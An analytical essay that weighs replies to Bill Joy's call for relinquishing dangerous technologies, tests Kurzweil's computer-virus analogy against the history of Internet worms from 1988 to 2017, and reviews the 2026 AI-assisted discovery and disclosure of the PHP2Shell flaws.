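The philosopher Max More criticised Joy within weeks, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that relinquishment could not work because six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies with such large medical, economic and military benefits. Governments had already failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are much easier to detect. If only responsible countries gave up the research, they would be disarming themselves. More wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and to concentrate on defences against them.

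His second reason was moral. Billions of people suffer from illnesses that these technologies might cure, and he counted the deaths caused by delay against Joy's policy. He went further than most critics would, saying that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because he valued progress and the search for knowledge above mere survival. Someone who rejects that ranking can still accept his first argument.

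The nuclear example supports More's argument less than he thought. Nuclear weapons have spread to far fewer countries than Kennedy feared, so an imperfect restriction can still achieve a lot. More's call for faster development also conflicts with Drexler's point that replicators are easier to build than shields. If Drexler is right, speeding up the whole field brings the danger closer before the defence exists. It would be safer to speed up only the protective work, an approach now known as differential technology development. More also dismissed genetic engineering as an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and AI, but Ord and others now rank engineered pandemics among the greatest risks.

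Kurzweil took a more moderate position than Joy. He accepted that a routine laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. His reply had five steps.

1. The technologies bring benefits that few people would give up. Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because someone might misuse the technology.
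2. A whole field such as nanotechnology is too broad to ban, because many separate projects contribute to it for different reasons and all of technology tends towards smaller devices.
3. A broad ban would drive the work underground, where it would continue without ethics or regulation. Terrorists and other irresponsible people would then be the only experts.
4. Narrow bans are right. Kurzweil called this "fine-grained" relinquishment.
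5. Regulators, police surveillance and defences designed for each technology should deal with the remaining dangers.

Kurzweil gave two examples of narrow bans. The first was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, asking researchers not to make physical machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. The second was a ban on self-copying machines that carry their own complete instructions. In Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", each machine would instead have to receive its instructions from a secure central server, so copying would stop if the server stopped transmitting. Living cells carry their instructions in their DNA, so this safeguard would not work for ordinary organisms.

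Kurzweil overstated the third step. Research that goes underground loses most of its funding, staff, suppliers and published results, so it would hardly continue "unimpeded". A ban would do little to stop work that one person can do with ordinary equipment, but it could delay a project that requires hundreds of specialists and many years. Relinquishment is therefore most promising early, before the hard part is done, as with mirror bacteria.

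Narrow bans have the opposite weakness. Researchers give up little under them, so careful ones will probably accept them, but the people Joy feared most would ignore them, as More pointed out even while supporting such measures. A terrorist able to build a self-copying machine could leave out the link to the central server. The guideline and the broadcast architecture mainly prevent accidents, so the defences in the fifth step would have to stop deliberate attacks. It therefore matters whether such defences can work, and Kurzweil offered only one test case.

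### Computer viruses as a test case

Kurzweil's test case was the computer virus, a self-copying thing made entirely by people. When viruses first appeared, some observers feared they would become sophisticated enough to destroy the computer networks they infected. Kurzweil wrote that an "immune system" had evolved in response and had been largely effective. He estimated the damage at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit people receive from computers and communication links, but gave no source or calculation for this figure.

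A ratio of damage to benefit is a sensible measure when losses are limited and people can repair them. It is of little use for a technology whose first serious failure would be final. Suppose a defence stops 99.9% of attacks and each attack is independent.

| Number of attacks | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
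| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

For computer viruses, the relevant column is the middle one. Ten successful outbreaks out of 10,000 would be expensive, but people would clean up their machines and carry on. If a single success could end civilisation, the last column becomes the relevant one, and the same defence would almost certainly fail. To have a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 such attacks, defenders would need to stop all but about one in 95,000. A good record against viruses is no evidence that anyone can do that.

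The virus defences also depended on earlier infections, because antivirus programs in 2000 mostly recognised viruses that had already infected someone. A company obtained a sample, worked out how to identify it and sent an update to its customers. Defenders cannot learn this way if the first failure is unrecoverable. Joy had anticipated part of this objection in his original essay. He called replication on computer networks a nuisance that at worst disables a machine or takes down a network, and contrasted it with physical damage from the newer technologies.

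Kurzweil also relied on a single favourable case, computer viruses. Joy had mentioned a less encouraging one, the spread of antibiotic resistance. Antibiotics were also an effective defence against something that copies itself, but bacteria evolved resistance as people overused the drugs. Bacteria are at least as good a comparison for an engineered pathogen as software is.

The test case supports the more modest conclusion that self-replication does not guarantee the attacker's success, because defenders can also copy and distribute their remedies. This counts against Joy's claim that defence is hopeless, but it doesn't justify confidence in defences that have to work every time.

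### Will a deadlier threat get a stronger response in time?

Kurzweil anticipated the objection that computer viruses are not lethal, and argued that it strengthened his case. People release viruses partly because viruses rarely kill anyone, and society's response is relaxed for the same reason. He predicted that the response would be "vastly more intense" once self-copying things could kill on a large scale.

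The first half of this argument has some force. If deadliness discouraged nearly all attackers, so that there were 10 attacks and not 10,000, the defence in the table would succeed 99% of the time. But deadliness does not discourage people who want to cause mass death, and it does not prevent accidents. Rare attacks would also give defenders less practice. Computer virus writers gave antivirus companies a constant supply of new samples, whereas a defence against an engineered plague might face only one real test.

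The second half leaves out timing. An intense response that begins after the first disaster helps only if enough people survive and the damage can still be stopped. Self-replication makes this harder, because most of the growth comes at the end. Suppose machines double in number every day and would consume everything within reach in 40 days. On day 30 they have consumed only about 0.1% of it (1/2^10). If defenders first notice the machines that day, they have ten days left, however much money and effort they spend.

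History only partly supports Kurzweil. Most of the response to COVID-19 and nuclear weapons came after the harm had begun. The recombinant DNA pause and the warning about mirror life came before any harm, but in both cases scientists were only asked to refrain from certain research, which cost little. An active shield would cost far more, and governments would have to pay for it before anyone had experienced the danger.

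Kurzweil's later essay, *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, puts more weight on timing. It considers an attack in which tiny machines spread thinly through the living world before beginning to destroy it. Because the machines would already be widespread, the destruction would not have to travel from one place to another and could be very rapid. The essay concludes that an immune system must be in place before such an attack becomes possible, and that it must detect even small numbers of hidden replicators. Kurzweil thus agrees with the case for having safeguards first, but he still faces Drexler's difficulty that the tools needed to build the shield would also make the attack possible.

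## Internet malware from 1988 to 2017: did defences keep up?

The fastest and most destructive outbreaks of malicious software came after Kurzweil chose computer viruses as his test case. Most were worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help. A virus in the narrow sense needs someone to pass it on, for example by opening an infected file. Worms are the closest thing on the Internet to the self-copying machines that worried Joy. They are also unusually well documented, because infected machines send out traffic that researchers can count.

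### A network for people who trusted each other

The Internet grew out of Arpanet, an experimental network that the US Defense Department set up in 1969. The number of connected computers rose from about 200 in 1982 to more than 60,000 by early 1989. According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, nobody was in charge of the whole network. Each university or agency looked after the security of its own machines, often leaving the job to researchers who did it part-time.

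The network's design also left security to its users. *Rethinking the design of the Internet* (Clark and Blumenthal, 2000) calls the principle the end-to-end argument. The core of the network only carries data, and the computers at the edges do everything else, including deciding whether the data is welcome. This kept the core cheap and let anyone launch a new service, such as the World Wide Web, without asking permission, but the core did little to stop harmful traffic. Clark and Blumenthal describe the early Internet as "a group of mutually trusting users" and say that this model is gone forever.

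The Internet's designers had thought about security. David Clark, one of its early architects, told the Washington Post in 2015 that they knew there were untrustworthy people but "thought we could exclude them" (quoted in *Internet of Crime?*, a 2015 blog article about the newspaper's series). Excluding them became impossible once the network was open to the public.

Some of the pioneers doubt they could have done much better. Vint Cerf, who helped design the Internet's basic protocols, says in SC Magazine's *Turning 30 World Wide Web SC and security grow up together* that building in encryption might have made the network too difficult to adopt. CTVotersCount's *Net of Insecurity* quotes David Crocker, another early engineer, as saying that nobody knows how to solve these problems even now, so it is silly to think anyone could have solved them decades ago.

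A network that had to be secure against every future user might never have been built, which is a problem for the view that safeguards should come first. This objection is most persuasive for encryption, which at first required separate, expensive hardware, but it doesn't excuse neglecting simple precautions. GAO cites a study in which researchers guessed up to 30% of passwords from the account name and a few variations on it.

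Researchers had also recognised the danger of worms before 1988. Moore, Shannon and Brown's *Code-Red*, a study of a later outbreak, describes how two researchers at Xerox wrote worms in 1982 to do useful jobs such as posting announcements. Researchers abandoned the idea after concluding that a malfunction could have dire consequences. This small-scale relinquishment did not stop someone else from releasing a worm six years later.

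### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a short program onto the Internet. It exploited two flaws in common system software, guessed weak passwords, and used a feature that let people move between trusted machines without a password. It ran on two makes of computer, one of them from Joy's company, Sun Microsystems. The first reports came at 9 p.m., and by early morning the program had reached thousands of machines. It destroyed nothing, but it copied itself so often that the computers became too slow to use.

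GAO traced the usual figure of 6,000 machines infected by the 1988 Morris worm to an estimate that it had infected 10% of the computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Someone then applied that rate to all 60,000 computers on the Internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought the true number was between 1,000 and 3,000.

University experts analysed the worm within a day. A group at Berkeley had posted patches (updates that remove a software flaw) by late on 3 November, and most sites were clear by the next evening. But the response was improvised. People who noticed the worm did not know whom to tell. Many sites disconnected themselves from the Internet, which protected them but also cut them off from news of the fixes. In response, the Defense Department's research agency set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University in mid-November.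 It had five staff and more than 100 specialists on call, but no authority to enforce its advice.

Writing the patches took less time than distributing them. More than a month later, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied them to their customers. Officials at one company said that each fix needed about 12 versions for its different computers, and that sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars.

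Such delays allowed two break-ins at the end of 1988 through a different flaw, which Berkeley had patched in October. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was still waiting for another manufacturer's version of the patch. Mitre, a research organisation, had patched many of its computers but missed the one that the intruders found. GAO also noted that publishing a patch reveals the flaw and so starts a race between intruders and the people who have to install the patch, a dilemma that software companies still face.

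### Code Red and Slammer

On 18 June 2001 a security company announced a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. A worm called Code Red began to exploit the flaw on 12 July. It spread slowly at first because every copy tried the same list of addresses. A corrected version appeared on 19 July. It infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, at a peak rate of over 2,000 a minute, and stopped at midnight only because its author had programmed it to.

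Moore and colleagues then tested a random sample of 10,000 of these computers each day to see whether their owners had installed the patch. Patching was slow in late July, despite heavy news coverage and a prediction that the worm would restart on 1 August. It did, and infected about 275,000 machines that day. The patched share rose substantially only after that, from 32% to 64%. By mid-August, it was about 66% in Britain and 13% in China.

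The number of active infections rose each morning and fell each evening, which suggested that many of the machines were office desktops. Their users probably did not know they were running a web server, so they would not have realised that a warning to people who ran web servers applied to them.

Slammer, also called Sapphire, spread too fast for even a prompt response to help. It began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red. At that rate, the number grows more than a hundredfold in a minute (2^(60/8.5) ≈ 133). Slammer reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. Its traffic disabled cash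 machines and forced airlines to cancel flights.

Within an hour many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic. This relieved the congestion, but almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic. They also noted that Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier.

Microsoft already had part of an automatic defence. Windows XP, released in 2001, included a firewall, which blocks unwanted incoming connections, but Microsoft shipped it switched off. In August 2003 another worm, Blaster, spread widely among home computers. A year later Microsoft issued a major update that switched the firewall on by default and pressed users to accept automatic updates. A firewall can protect someone who has never heard of a flaw, even before a patch exists. The Code Red survey had shown that this kind of safeguard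 was necessary, and it came nearly 16 years after the Morris worm. Even so, Conficker infected millions of Windows machines from November 2008, a month after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used.

### WannaCry and the patch that people had not installed

WannaCry struck on 12 May 2017. It encrypted the files on each computer it infected and demanded a ransom to unlock them. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, records that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

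WannaCry exploited a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had found and kept secret for its own use. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and in April an anonymous group published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. Users of current versions of Windows had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry appeared.

WannaCry badly affected England's National Health Service (NHS), although the NHS was not a specific target. Digital Health's *WannaCry impact on NHS considerably larger than previously suggested* (2017) reports that the attack affected at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services, up from an earlier count of 48. NHS England estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were lost. Computing's *NHS could have avoided WannaCry simply by patching Windows 7* quotes the auditors' finding that every infected NHS organisation was running unpatched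 or unsupported versions of Windows. Managing their firewalls properly would have protected them even without the patch.

The trusts had also been warned. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS trusts were warned about WannaCry cyber attack, NAO report finds*, the NHS's technology body had sent critical alerts about patching two months before the attack. In 2014 the government had told trusts to plan their move away from old software, but the Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether they had done so. The National Audit Office found that the department itself had been warned about cyber attacks on the NHS a year before WannaCry. The department did not formally reply until July 2017, two months after the attack.

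The reasons for this go beyond carelessness in one health service. Twenty-eight years earlier, administrators had told GAO why they did not install patches. They looked after computers part-time, they feared that an update would introduce new errors, and staff at some sites did not know who was responsible. Hospitals also have equipment, such as scanners, that may work only with an old version of Windows.

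The 200,000 infected computers were a tiny fraction of the billion or more that ran Windows. If the window of exposure is said to end once a safeguard protects most of those at risk, it can end too early, because the unprotected minority may be concentrated in places like hospitals, where failures do unusual harm. In 2018 the government agreed a central deal with Microsoft to move the NHS to a newer version of Windows, so that protection would depend less on each trust.

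The next outbreak exposed a weakness in automatic updating. NotPetya began in Ukraine on 27 June 2017, after attackers tampered with the updates of a widely used accounting program, so customers who updated promptly installed the malware. NotPetya exploited the same Windows flaw as WannaCry, which Microsoft had patched 105 days earlier, but it also collected passwords, so it could spread from an unpatched machine to patched ones on the same network. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not recover the files.

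The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. The malware spread far beyond Ukraine, to companies including the Danish shipping line Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. A White House assessment, which a former official confirmed to Wired in 2018, put the total damage at more than $10 billion. No general safeguard comparable to the response team of 1988 or the firewall of 2004 followed. Security experts mostly repeated existing advice, such as keeping backups offline and dividing networks into separate parts.

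| Outbreak | Time since patch | Estimated reach | Main safeguard that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | no patch yet | 1,000 to 6,000 computers | first emergency response team |
| Code Red, 2001 | 23 days | 359,000 in under 14 hours | firewalls on by default and automatic updates (2004) |
| Slammer, 2003 | 6 months | at least 75,000, most within 10 minutes | the same |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 59 days | over 200,000 | central Windows upgrade for the NHS |
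| NotPetya, 2017 | 105 days | companies in many countries | no comparable new one |

None of these worms after 1988 depended on a flaw that Microsoft had yet to fix. The important delay was in installing the fixes. Automatic updates shorten that delay, but they also let one supplier change millions of machines at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. This was a mild case of what Joy had feared from active shields, that a defence would damage what it protects.

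### Testing Kurzweil's figure

Kurzweil estimated that viruses cost less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers and networks. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for recovering from Code Red and a related worm. For Kurzweil's estimate to hold, the benefit in 2001 would have to exceed $2.6 trillion, or about 8% of world economic output that year. The $2.6 billion estimate comes from Computer Economics, a research firm, which put the cost of all malicious software in 2000 at about $17 billion.

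The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the security company McAfee estimated that cybercrime cost the world up to $600 billion in 2017. This is the best-known estimate from the period, and it includes stolen trade secrets and online fraud as well as malware.

| Damage counted | Estimated cost | Benefit needed to keep it at 0.1% | Compared with world output that year |
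|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red and related worm, 2001 | $2.6 billion | $2.6 trillion | about 8% |
| All malicious software, 2000 | $17 billion | $17 trillion | about half |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | $10 trillion | about 12% |
| All cybercrime, 2017 | $600 billion | $600 trillion | over seven times |

Published estimates of the Internet's value differ mainly in what they include. In 2012 the Boston Consulting Group forecast that the Internet economy of the G20 countries would be worth $4.2 trillion in 2016. NotPetya cost about 0.24% of that amount, and all cybercrime about 14%.

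But economic output leaves out most of the value of free services. In a survey published in 2019, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers found that the typical American user would want about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. If 200 million people valued them that highly, search would be worth $3.5 trillion a year in the United States alone. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, but the true benefit is probably well above $4.2 trillion. If it were $20 trillion worldwide, the damage from NotPetya would be 0.05% of the benefit, within Kurzweil's limit, but the damage from all cybercrime would be 3%, thirty times the limit.

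Kurzweil's figure is therefore plausible for a single worm if we count the benefit generously. It is doubtful for all the malicious software of 2000, the year he wrote, and far too low for cybercrime as a whole. He was writing only about self-copying software, so the wider total does not refute him. But that total matters to anyone who treats the Internet as evidence that society copes well with a dangerous technology, because the criminals behind the other losses use the same network and often exploit the same flaws.

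Malware now makes up a small part of reported losses from Internet crime. In April 2025 the FBI said that victims had reported losing $16.6 billion in 2024, a third more than the year before. Investment fraud accounted for about $6.6 billion of this and ransomware for only about $12 million. The ransomware figure leaves out lost business and repairs, and many companies never report an attack, so the real cost is much higher. Even so, most of the reported losses came from deception, which software patches do little to prevent.

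All of these estimates are imprecise. The Harvard researcher estimated that the Morris worm caused between $100,000 and $10 million in losses. Based on GAO's figures, government and universities were spending at least $250 million on the network at about that time. The damage was thus between 0.04% and 4% of that spending, a range that includes Kurzweil's 0.1%. Since estimates for one small, well-studied outbreak can differ by a factor of 100, the worldwide totals are good only for rough comparisons.

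### Why late defences were good enough

Defenders were late every time, but the Internet still recovered, partly because most of the damage was repairable. Restarting a computer removed Code Red from its memory, although the worm could reinfect it until someone installed the patch. Owners could restore deleted or encrypted files if they had kept copies. The important exceptions were outside the computers, since hospitals can't always make up for delayed treatment.

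People could also rebuild whole machines. Maersk's chairman said that after NotPetya the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. This was possible because suppliers, other companies and most of the Internet were still working. Even Slammer infected only about 0.04% of the more than 170 million computers then connected. An outbreak that disabled most machines at once would have been much harder to repair, because the people rebuilding them would also have lost the means to communicate and order replacements.

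Cheap distribution of patches also helped, but it had to be developed. In 1988, distributing a patch could cost a manufacturer millions of dollars. By 2001 anyone could download a patch, though not entirely reliably. Code Red infected Microsoft's own update site, and some machines were reinfected while their owners were trying to patch them. Automatic updating later removed much of the remaining effort, at least for home users.

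The last condition is that most online criminals want money. They need victims who can pay and a working Internet, so they have little reason to destroy either. This explains much of everyday cybercrime, but less about the large worms. Morris was not after money, and Code Red and Slammer included no ransom demand. WannaCry did, but it collected only about $140,000. NotPetya's ransom demand disguised sabotage. A worm's design often limited the damage it did, and sometimes mistakes in its code did too.

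### Luck and restraint

In *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, Moore and Shannon (2001) wrote that the Internet had "dodged a bullet". Code Red could easily have corrupted data or wiped hard drives. Its creator also programmed infected machines to flood the White House website with traffic, but gave them a fixed IP address, which made the attack trivially easy to disable. Moore and Shannon thought everyone should be uncomfortable with how much the Internet's stability depended on luck rather than diligence.

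The Morris worm and Slammer could both have done more harm than they did. Neither carried destructive instructions, but experts told GAO that with small changes the Morris worm could have erased files, or altered them unnoticed for weeks. Slammer also used a channel that operators could block without disrupting much else. Moore and colleagues point out that if it had used ordinary web traffic, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm. If Slammer had stopped transmitting after ten minutes, it could have left more than 75,000 compromised machines available for later use, many of which might never have been identified.

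Luck also helped in 2017. The WannaCry worm checked for a certain web address and stopped if the address responded. A researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered the address on the first day to study the worm, and only afterwards discovered that he had halted it. Maersk lost almost every copy of the records that controlled access to its network to another piece of malware, NotPetya. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the office there before NotPetya could reach it.

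Three harmless worms are weak evidence of what people who write worms intend. If half of all such people wanted to destroy data, there would still be a one in eight chance that none of the first three did (0.5^3). Attackers who intend some restraint can also fail to achieve it. NotPetya was aimed mainly at Ukraine, but it spread back to Russia and hit the state oil company Rosneft.

In 2004 Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, who had both worked on the Slammer study, estimated that a plausible worst-case worm could do $50 billion or more of direct damage in the United States. That was about 0.4% of the American economy at the time. On this evidence, luck explains much of why the losses were so low, but the country could still have rebuilt after worse luck. Their estimate covered lost work, lost data, repairs and ruined machines, at a time when far fewer hospitals, factories and power grids depended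 on the Internet.

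## Software flaws found by AI in 2026: a head start for defenders and its limits

Finding a new flaw in widely used software used to take rare skill and a lot of time. In 2026, AI systems became able to do much of this work, which could help attackers as well as defenders because both look for the same flaws. Two AI companies gave people who maintain or protect important software early access to strong models, so that they could repair as many flaws as possible before attackers had anything comparable.

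### Letting defenders search first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws Anthropic considered too dangerous for a general release. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and about 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. More than 99% of them had no patch yet, so Anthropic kept almost all the details secret. This followed the usual practice of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder publishes a flaw only when its patch is released.

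In May Anthropic published figures for its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model had flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. The number patched was low partly because many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

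The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tested Mythos Preview's ability to attack a simulated company network. A complete takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the later version would do better by at least this much nearly one time in five even if the two were equally capable. The simulation also had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results apply best to poorly defended networks. Within weeks another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had completed the same attack, which suggests that a head start of this kind may be short.

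OpenAI's programme Patch the Planet supports researchers who search open-source software for flaws with its models. Its founding partner is Calif, a small Californian security company. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) links the programme to what OpenAI calls the "Defender's Window", the time in which defenders can use the best models before attackers have similar ones. OpenAI began using the phrase after its own models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI reports flaws privately by default, and an engineer reviews every finding from an automated system before the company sends it.

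### A problem that developers noticed in 2024

The best-known result of Patch the Planet concerns PHP, a free programming language that runs on web servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* cites an estimate that about 70% of websites whose server language is known use PHP. Wikipedia and the many sites built with WordPress are among them.

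In 2024 the security company Quarkslab spent two months auditing PHP's code. According to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025), the audit focused on the most critical parts because its budget was limited. While working on the findings, a PHP developer noticed that the software could mishandle its internal data after running out of memory. Nobody knew of a way to exploit this flaw, and the developers gave priority to problems with a clear impact.

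Every proposed repair also had a drawback. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) reports that some might have broken existing websites or made servers easier to crash, and others would have forced outside developers to change their extensions. The security team couldn't reach the consensus it wanted. ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) recounts that the team also feared the consequences of publishing a wrong fix, so work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the language, later called the delay "a structural failure".

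In May 2026 the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant to set up a larger security team. At the foundation's request, Calif began its own audit on 30 July, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported that outsiders could use the problem from 2024 to run their own programs on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported another route of attack on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September. The PHP project treated these findings as two related vulnerabilities, which became known as PHP2Shell, and rated each 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

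People had examined this problem for two years without finding a way to exploit it, but researchers using AI found one within two weeks. A Wiz researcher told WIRED that the flaw had gone unrepaired because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one", though this gives the AI too much credit. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* quotes a security consultant, Daniel Card, as saying that a human decided where to look. Even so, the case weakens the argument for postponing repairs to flaws that look too hard to exploit, a common practice that was once sensible. Many other projects probably have similar known flaws that they haven't repaired.

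### How the secret got out

The repair took about ten weeks because it required major changes to the core of PHP. Meanwhile, more people had to be told about the flaw. Most administrators get PHP from a Linux distributor or a hosting company, so those companies needed the patches in advance so that everyone could update at once. The PHP project planned to publish on 22 October at 14:00 UTC.

The plan failed two days before that. *PHP2Shell*, by the web traffic filtering company Fastly, combines the PHP Foundation's account with Fastly's own measurements. The table also includes an earlier attempt that Amazon found.

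| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on an Amazon decoy server |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers spread on forums and social media |
| 20 October, 19:30 | The PHP project announces the coming release and moves it forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake, then deletes it |
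| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after PHP2Shell |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard releases software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP project releases the patches |

One of the first people to post the identification numbers was a self-employed consultant with no link to the project. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* quotes his apology, in which he says his contact had told him there was no embargo. The numbers included no technical details, but everyone could tell from them that something serious was wrong with PHP.

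Chainguard had received the patches early, on the understanding that it would wait to release them. The PHP Foundation accused it of letting attackers study the fix for more than six hours while other users had no access. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised but later told POLITICO that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. Others dispute this, according to Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*.

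The measurements partly support both sides. Fastly saw an attack kit more than two hours before Chainguard's release, so the release did not start the attacks. But nobody has shown that these early attempts could have worked on real servers, and the release gave attackers more information. OpenAI has said that, as far as it knows, AI found the flaws before attackers did. The attempt Amazon discovered is consistent with that, because it came two months after Calif's report, but it suggests that someone outside the trusted group knew about the flaws at least four days before the patch.

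Telling more organisations about a flaw lets more of them prepare defences, but also makes a leak more likely. If 100 organisations each have a 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one does is 63% (1 − 0.99^100). Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a procedure OpenAI has since proposed for flaws that affect many products. A small group would first build and test the fix. Organisations that protect many others would be told next, then governments, then more distributors and operators, and each would learn only what its job requires. OpenAI also asks how long such a flaw should stay secret, but has no answer yet. A longer period gives defenders more time to test the patch, but also allows more time for someone to leak the flaw or find it independently.

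### Millions of attempts and few confirmed break-ins

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the release. In The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, reports tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes afterwards, hundreds of thousands within two hours and then millions. These figures overstate the number of attackers, since one person can send many requests. Some requests may also have been harmless. Senders labelled about a third of the traffic that Fastly collected from tools named after PHP2Shell as defensive checks.

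Officials advised anyone who could not update immediately to disconnect. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. The Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia also went offline. Japan's finance ministry and the bank Mitsubishi UFJ suspended some services. Australia's cyber security agency took down the website that carried its advice about the flaws.

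By the afternoon of 22 October, no one had confirmed a successful attack. ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* notes that the security company Sophos had reported one and then withdrawn the report. Break-ins followed. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks on Check Point security gateways from 30 October, some involving destructive tools. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that hackers with suspected links to China entered a network affiliated with the US government, and that a security company identified dozens of compromised firewalls.

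About three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported that only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed and that some experts thought the threat was overblown. They had good reason, because modern servers shuffle where programs sit in memory, which makes this kind of attack hard to carry out reliably. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes a researcher who found that most of the publicly available attack programs didn't work on real systems.

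The precautions may have helped to keep the number of break-ins small, so the low count doesn't show that they were unnecessary. Cloudflare had its filters running about nine hours before the patch came out, and many of the most exposed organisations had shut their sites. Intruders also try to stay hidden, so more cases may come to light. The shutdowns caused most of the visible disruption, but on balance they seem reasonable for a few days. They would be much harder to justify if alarms of this size came every month.

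### Finding is easier than fixing

Alarms may become more frequent. On 19 November the PHP project fixed 18 more vulnerabilities, seven of them critical, though it said the critical ones could be exploited only in unusual setups. A security company had found one of the seven with AI models. Microsoft's monthly release for October contained about 1,400 fixes, compared with around 100 in a typical month in 2025. Google reported that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month had doubled. These increases mean more work for the people who write patches and those who install them, but they do not mean that software is getting worse, since most of the flaws may be old.

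PHP has few people to do that work. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that the foundation has one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time. Since July 2026, the project has published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, according to @IT. AI helps sort the reports, but the foundation says a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

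AI can report flaws in a form that saves maintainers time. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes an engineer who scanned other PHP projects and wrote a short program to reproduce each suspected flaw. The maintainers then decided whether it was a security problem, an ordinary bug or a mistake. IT之家's *影响约 70% 网站* reports that OpenAI has promised $1 billion of subsidised access to its models for organisations that run critical services with few security resources. This will help them find flaws and respond to attacks. It would have done less for PHP between 2024 and 2026, when the developers already knew about the problem but lacked the time and authority to choose a repair. The PHP Foundation has asked the companies and governments that depend on PHP for steady funding.

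Server owners also have to install a finished patch. When the flaws became public, about 73% of PHP installations ran versions that the project no longer supported, and nearly 8% ran version 5, whose support ended in 2018. Many owners had stayed on old versions because upgrading meant revising their websites' code. The PHP project's *News Archive* (2026) says that the flaws were severe enough for the project to publish minimal repairs for three unsupported versions, and some commercial suppliers repaired even older ones. But an owner who has ignored updates for years may never hear of these repairs. PHP 8.2, one of the four versions that received a regular patch, loses support at the end of 2026.

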